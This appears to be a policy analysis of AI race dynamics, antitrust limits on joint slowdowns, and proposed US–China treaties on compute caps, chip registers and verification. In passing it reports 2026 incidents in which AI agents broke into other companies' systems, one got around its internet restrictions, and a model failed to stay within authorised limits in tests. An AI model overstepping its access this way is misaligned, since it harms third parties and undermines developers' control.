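Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and teams often defected from them. When facilitators asked each team in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one with significant research resources did not. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to prevent it from finishing. A field of four was small enough for everyone to negotiate, but racing still occurred.

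The games do not show what would have happened with two teams or with ten. In early versions, the designers added teams that lacked advanced research capacity, and these teams tended not to affect the outcome much. This fits the idea that the number of strong competitors matters more than the total number.

The evidence has clear weaknesses. The three facilitators designed the game, influenced its stories and helped write the study. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The game had victory conditions, and real executives have more to lose than players, who did not suffer the effects of the simulated disasters they caused.

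### Restraint in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and both then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that was meant to prepare the company's latest models for release, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

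OpenAI went further after an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, it announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters later relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

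These decisions contradict the simplest version of the model, in which a developer with a close rival takes few precautions. They also differ from the games, where no team delayed deployment over safety. But the August pauses may have cost little. Epoch AI's September scores put OpenAI's best model two points ahead of Anthropic's, while the frontier was rising by about 14 points a year:

2 ÷ 14 × 52 ≈ 7 weeks

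If OpenAI had a similar lead in August, it could have stopped all progress for two weeks and stayed ahead. It stopped only part of its training. This is consistent with a leader taking precautions up to the size of its lead, though the scores are too imprecise for a close test.

The companies also had reasons to pause that the models leave out. The incidents harmed other businesses and exposed OpenAI and Anthropic to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A developer that suffers such consequences itself will be more careful even if its rivals are not. The pauses show that a company can hold back alone after an incident, but not that it would do so before one, or for as long as it might take to solve a serious problem. At least one rival did not wait: Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, less than a week after OpenAI's broader pause became public.

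On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made a comparable commitment to a slower pace.

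Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own delay as an example. A company can consistently support caution in its own work without wanting a joint limit. But with only about five developers at that level of compute, one refusal leaves a large gap in any agreement.

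Embedded evaluators could still help by confirming that a rival is keeping its precautions, which would give a developer less reason to drop its own. This possibility is outside the models, in which teams may learn each other's capabilities but cannot make binding promises about safety. The evaluators would have to avoid revealing how close the rival is in capability, since in a decisive race that knowledge can increase the risk.

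### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, who then led Nvidia. The first five represent the American developers with the most compute, and Huang represents their largest outside chip supplier. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

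The one-page document asks each company for four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The controls must also ensure that models do not unintentionally hack into other systems, as had happened that summer. But the Accord is voluntary, and as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could comply while holding their models to different standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage suggesting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

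The reported terms do not require anyone to slow down, delay a model or stop training after a failed audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could improve safety if customers, insurers or the public learned the results. If the reports stay inside each company, they will give rivals no new reason to trust one another.

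The Accord is some evidence that a small field makes agreement easier, because the leaders of every American developer in the top group could meet in one room and sign the same document. However, its terms required little of them, and they signed it with a president who opposed slowing down. It therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the same five developers could agree on a burdensome limit. It also included no Chinese developer.

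### The case against a small field

Even if fewer developers would race less, a small field has drawbacks. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training a model is very expensive, while serving another customer costs comparatively little, so the largest seller can spread the cost of training over the most customers. A dominant developer could charge high prices or favour its own products over those of companies that build on its models.

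In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It warned that companies controlling inputs such as chips and data could use that control to shut out rivals. A government that restricted access to compute to limit the number of developers would create the barrier that competition authorities are trying to prevent.

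Vipra and Korinek expected stronger competition behind the frontier, and this has held up well. Open-weight models a few months behind the leaders limit what anyone can charge for older capabilities. Market power is therefore mainly a concern for customers who need the best model, unless controls also remove the trailing developers.

Political power may be harder to limit than prices. A government that depends on a few companies for an important technology will struggle to punish them. In the simulation games, partnerships between the US government and AI companies often left the companies with the final decision on deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the companies' wealth and influence also helped them avoid government control. In the race model, reducing the field to a single developer lowers risk by far the most, but that developer would also have the most political power.

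Fewer developers can also mean less outside scrutiny. If most experts on frontier models work for three companies, few people can criticise those companies knowledgeably and independently. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without permission but can test a closed one only as far as its owner allows. Competing companies also have reasons to find and publicise each other's faults.

Supporters of having few developers can reply that each additional developer could cause an accident, even if nobody is racing. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% with five developers and 18% with ten. Supporters can also argue that regulators could supervise a few companies closely, much as they supervise electricity monopolies. Vipra and Korinek themselves recommended safety and quality standards for the most capable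 models, because customers with few alternatives can't enforce such standards by switching providers.

The strength of these replies depends on the regulator. Close supervision of five companies would probably be safer than loose supervision of ten. But if the five mostly supervise themselves, as under the Accord, the public gets the drawbacks of concentration without the main benefit. The race model gives little reason to accept this, since halving a field of ten reduces the risk only slightly.

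### Antitrust limits on slowing down

Developers that wanted to slow down together would also face competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. A company may pause training on its own, but five companies that agree to pause together risk criminal charges and claims for triple damages from customers.

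Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law assumes that competition serves the public and does not let competitors decide otherwise. An agreement to slow research can also break the law. In 1969, American car manufacturers settled a government case alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls.

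The car manufacturers were accused of holding back a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be holding back a possible danger. A court might consider that difference, but a company could not rely on it. Common testing standards are legally safer than a shared limit on training, especially if companies remain free to exceed them and outsiders can take part. The standards meetings planned under the Accord could meet these conditions, as long as the companies did not use them to coordinate release dates.

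Companies and the government have several legal ways to go further. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Congress could exempt safety agreements, or require every developer to pause under the same conditions, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

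All these solutions require the US government's cooperation, so antitrust is less of an obstacle to a slowdown the government supports than to one the companies arrange themselves. An American exemption would not protect the companies from European competition law, and it would not bring the Chinese developers a few months behind them into the slowdown.

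## What agreements between states assume

Researchers have drafted agreements between governments that could bind both American and Chinese developers. Most of the drafts rely on compute, because one government can count another's chips more easily than it can learn what the other's researchers know. They differ in how much training they would allow and in what happens to a state that breaks the rules.

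### Inspections in exchange for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency and an export agreement modelled on two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for nuclear material and inspects the sites that hold it. Belfield's International AI Agency would set standards for frontier training, check that companies and governments meet them, and share the benefits of AI among its members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts nuclear exports to states that do not follow the IAEA's safeguards. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state the AI agency had not certified.

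Under this design, national regulators would require notice of training runs above a threshold, initially 10²⁶ FLOP, and might later require approval, but there would be no cap on training. A state that refused inspection would lose access to new chips. This penalty would take time to work, because the state could keep using its existing chips until they were too old to compete.

The agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which dominate the chip supply chain. Belfield expects China to stay out because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. The plan could pressure a Gulf state that imports all its chips, but it would affect China much less, since China already faces restrictions and makes some of its own chips.

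It would also take a long time to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members didn't agree on model terms for its inspections until the early 1970s.

### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a much stricter draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They believe that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with today's methods. Their limits are:

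| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban starts at 1/500 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4 and about 1/6 of that for Kimi K2.5. Cursor's extra training of Kimi K2.5 would have used more than 300 times the compute allowed for existing models. The agreement's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

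Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit so that nobody could break the main ban quickly on unmonitored hardware. With 8-bit arithmetic and half the chips' peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2 years

The American export rule of November 2026 applies from 758 H100s, so the draft would require monitoring of clusters nearly fifty times smaller.

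The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because otherwise the chip limits would gradually lose their effect. To verify compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But restricting what researchers may publish would raise constitutional problems in the United States, where no court has settled whether the government may treat privately developed nuclear knowledge as secret.

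An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. It could respond to a violation with extra monitoring, confiscation of hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the facilities of a state, inside or outside the agreement, that it credibly believed was building superintelligence. Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack if it was necessary and proportionate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory, so the threat of attack is most credible against weaker states.

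### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way for states to restrain rivals without any agreement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival close to dominance in AI sabotages the rival's project, first by covert cyberattack and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Because each side expects this, neither tries to get too far ahead. The strategy has no fixed cap or members, and its only penalty is sabotage.

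States can threaten to interfere with each other's AI projects because a project with hundreds of thousands of chips is easy to find and hard to move. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this arrangement is stable only while projects remain visible and vulnerable. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government watch and interfere. In their own judgement, they rate the risk of war as high under this strategy and low under a coordinated halt, which they favour.

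Deterrence also needs a recognisable line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a developer approaches a dangerous capability over months of ordinary work, so its rival may strike too early or too late. But deterrence requires much less trust than the MIRI draft does, and both governments already have some ability to spy on and sabotage data centres.

### Declaring and locating chips

Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could compare the register with sales records. Belfield suggests starting a registry with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which would cover most American chips but not Huawei's.

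Inspectors would then confirm that the chips are where the register places them. They can do this today by visiting and counting, and they need not count every chip. If 1% of the chips declared at a large site are missing, a random check of 300 will probably reveal it:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering a coded message from a nearby server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. This check fails if the owner can copy the chip's secret key to another machine, which a government might be able to do.

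### Checking what the chips did

Establishing what a declared chip has been doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one approach, in which operators declare their jobs and some of those jobs are rerun on secure chips to see whether the results match. Inspectors also compare the total declared work with what the whole site could have done, which they estimate with instruments such as power meters. If the declared jobs account for only part of the site's activity, the operator has to explain the rest.

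Enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require very precise accounting of computing use. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, so an operator could hide a banned run within a 10% error in the accounting. At the same speed, a site with a million H100s could reach the cap in 42 minutes.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also slow the connections between chips. Ordinary training needs much faster connections than inference, so a site with slow cables could still serve users but would struggle to train a large model. Methods such as DiLoCo weaken this safeguard by letting chips communicate less often. Reinforcement learning weakens it too, because most of its compute goes into generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference. Their draft agreement bans research into training methods that would help developers avoid monitoring, but DiLoCo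 is already public.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, it is now or will soon be possible to verify how much compute a developer has, where it is and how it is divided between training and inference. Power meters and network monitors that detect tampering could be added to existing data centres, though they would not show what a computation contained. Confidential computing, which recent chips support, lets two parties run an agreed test without revealing the model or the questions, but it is probably not secure against a determined government.

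Chips that could prove what they had computed would solve much of the problem, but they are not ready. The most optimistic experts consulted by the Board expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic considered it impossible. Scher and colleagues think two to five years of development is realistic, and had seen little progress by late 2025. Until such chips are ready, they would keep inspectors at the sites and switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

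### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors can examine only the sites they know about. To find others, governments would use satellites, electricity records, spies, sales data and whistleblowers. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues judge how easily these methods would find clusters of different sizes. The table adds how long each cluster would take to train a model at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, and how much power it would use before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure.

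| Hidden H100s | Power | Chance of finding them | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Low | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Probably high | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 125 MW | High | 7 hours | 29 days |

A state could therefore break the 10²⁴ FLOP cap with a cluster that might go undetected. At first it would gain little, since stronger models are already available to download. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be more worrying, but finishing one within a year takes a site large enough that intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing it. Detecting secret runs on the scale of today's largest is thus more practical than verifying the draft's own limit.

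Detection also has to lead to an inspection. The draft lets a member demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council must agree by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them. Without a similar rule, the two most important members would have to rely on their own intelligence about each other.

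That intelligence would face serious opposition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. This is plausible, since one company spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute.

### The shared assumptions

These designs depend, to different degrees, on seven assumptions:

1. The United States and China host nearly all capable developers.
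2. Both governments can bind their companies.
3. Inspectors can count the chips.
4. Neither state can build a hidden supply of chips.
5. The compute needed for a dangerous model does not fall quickly.
6. Outsiders cannot catch up while the agreement lasts.
7. Both states prefer mutual restraint to trying to win.

### Two states and their companies

The first assumption is largely true. Every developer that has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 is American, and the strongest followers are American or Chinese. France's Mistral is an exception, but it has not reached the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else did.

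The United States and China could agree between themselves to stop AI training, but they could not track new chips at the source without help from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, where other parts of the supply chain are located. Involving Taiwan would be especially awkward because China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Taiwan's acceptance of IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

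Both governments could make their companies follow an agreement, but they may choose not to. In 1998, the US Congress passed a law requiring American companies to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it could do the same for an AI agreement. The government could even seize privately owned chips if it paid compensation. The current administration is far from forcing companies to comply, as the voluntary White House Accord shows. The Chinese state has more direct control over companies, but it also wants them to succeed, and local governments may protect them. An American official would worry more about Beijing's willingness to stop Alibaba than about its ability to do so.

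### Chips that nobody has counted

Current estimates are not nearly accurate enough for a treaty. Epoch AI's highest figure for the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than five times its lowest, and the difference is larger than Anthropic's entire chip use at the end of 2025. Inspectors with access to sites and company records would produce much better estimates, but the owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to hide them. An amnesty might persuade some owners to declare their chips.

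China would have the same worry about American chips. The five largest American owners held roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A register that missed 1% would leave 140,000 unaccounted for, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. As the world's stock grows, a register must miss a smaller share to keep that number from rising.

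A hidden supply of new chips would be harder to create, because advanced factories are large, few and dependent on foreign machines. But China would not need a secret factory if it could divert part of a known factory's output. If 5% of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026 were diverted before they were registered, they would provide as much computing power as about 24,000 H100s and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

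To prevent such diversion, inspectors would have to follow chips through fabrication, packaging and assembly, and track the memory that goes into them. Scher and colleagues propose doing this at every factory and stopping production at any that inspectors could not monitor. China would have to open its most sensitive factories to the United States, which has been trying to hold them back.

### Progress during a freeze

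The fifth assumption is the weakest, as both Belfield and MIRI recognise. Belfield writes that large algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less useful, and MIRI's researchers want to ban research into such improvements for the same reason.

Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, shows how little margin the 10²⁴ limit leaves. It scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for that score falls threefold a year, the time until a permitted run can match it is:

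ln 5.8 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.6 years

That would be in late summer 2027. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take nine months, so a run within the limit could have matched Grok 4 by October 2026. A model that matches Grok 4 on tests is not necessarily dangerous, but negotiators who took the draft's numbers from 2025 would be agreeing to a weaker limit than the draft was meant to set. They could lower the cap, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters and more ordinary researchers under inspection.

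A research ban would slow this decline if it worked. Progress needs experiments, and large ones need monitored chips. But a few people with ordinary hardware can test small ideas, and Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors might miss such work.

A freeze also makes it easier for outsiders to catch up, because the leaders stop advancing. A company four months behind could catch up in about four months if it stayed outside the agreement and had enough chips. The draft addresses this by refusing chips and manufacturing equipment to non-members, though they could still rent monitored chips within the rules. Outside the agreement, France, Japan or a Gulf state would therefore struggle to expand but could still use what it already owned. An outsider could also start from an existing open-weight model, since those would remain available everywhere.

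### Restraint or victory

Even perfect inspections only reveal a violation. Whether a state cheats depends on what it expects to gain. Let G be the benefit of cheating without being caught, L the loss if caught, and d the chance of detection. Cheating pays when:

(1 − d) × G > d × L

If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be at least as large as the possible gain to deter a violation. At 90%, a penalty one-ninth the size of the gain is enough. Better verification can therefore make up for weak penalties, but not if a government believes that the winner will dominate the world, because it then sees the possible gain as enormous.

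Statements by American leaders suggest that they believe this. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead and called Chinese models dangerous. Trump also said that both presidents wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would not accept any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The MIRI draft would almost certainly destroy that much value, and it acknowledges that it would give up the American lead.

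China's preferences are harder to judge. Its government has called for AI to stay under human control, but that is easy to say. China is also behind the United States, so a freeze would suit it better, which gives American officials a reason to suspect any Chinese offer to stop.

Opinions could change after a serious accident. Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning that people may lose control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. US Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development. Neither government has adopted that position.

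### Two parties or many

An agreement between only the United States and China would be quicker to negotiate and change. Each side could check the other with its own satellites and spies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their early arms treaties, which had no inspections on the ground. A two-country agreement would also expose the secrets of fewer companies to fewer governments. But it would not bind the countries that make the chips or those that might try to catch up.

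An agreement with many members could close those gaps. It would also leave fewer places for a company to move to, and states that had helped write the rules would be more willing to enforce them. But it would take longer to reach, and each new member with a veto would make later changes harder. Belfield's version has many members but probably not China, so it could set common standards among allies without ending the main race.

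Scher and colleagues try to combine the two by starting with the United States and China and admitting other countries later. Most later members would have little power. The Council could amend the agreement without their consent, and a French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP in France would need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Countries might accept this to keep getting chips, but they would have reason to resent it. The NPT has survived a similar inequality for more than fifty years, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left.

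A narrower agreement would need fewer members. If the United States and China agreed only to notify each other of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the agreement would cover most of the relevant developers without monitoring every small cluster. It would test whether the two countries could exchange accurate information, though it would not stop anyone from training.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi did agree that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

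Talks resumed in 2026. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) links to a report of 11 November that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this is weak evidence for what the dialogue covers.

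An incident channel could be useful without any limit on compute. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems that summer. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese company, Washington could explain that the break-in was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. But the channel depends on each government knowing what its own companies' AI systems have done.

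Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made by AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

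The understanding goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but its status is unclear. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

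Counting chips would not help much to verify the two leaders' understanding, because a military can run a finished model on a small amount of hardware. An inspector who saw a person press a button also could not tell whether that person had made the decision. The understanding does not restrict training either. It is evidence that the two leaders can agree on a principle, but not that they would accept a limit on development or let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

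The United States is due to host the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December, which could give the two governments another chance to put something in writing.

### Can the same chips be a weapon and a safeguard?

The new American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China therefore has reason to see any American interest in where its chips are as part of the effort to restrict its access to them. A register of chips would help inspectors verify a treaty, but American officials could also use it to identify which Chinese companies had obtained smuggled chips and which data centres to sabotage if the agreement collapsed.

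In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden controls. Nvidia said they did not. Such location checks could also support a treaty, but China is unlikely to trust them in a chip that an American company designed under American export law. American export controls also encourage China to use Huawei's chips, whose security the United States would also be unlikely to trust.

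The controls could also help negotiations. They give the United States something to offer, and their customer checks and shipment reports produce records that a treaty register could use. Belfield argues that a certification scheme would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not. Similarly, the MIRI draft would let members trade chips with a presumption of approval and use them under supervision.

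Trading chip access for inspections would require China to believe that accepting inspections would bring it chips, and the United States to give up part of its advantage. The offer will lose value as Huawei's chips improve, so if American officials intend to make it, they have a stronger position while China still needs Nvidia's chips.

The United States and China could begin with equipment that both can check for themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that the parties check jointly for hidden backdoors, and that they build and guard neutral data centres together. American and Chinese engineers could also design power and network monitors, take random samples apart, and install the rest in a few data centres in each country. This trial would show whether inspectors could detect a large training run without learning the company's secrets, and neither country would have to stop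 training or lift its export controls.
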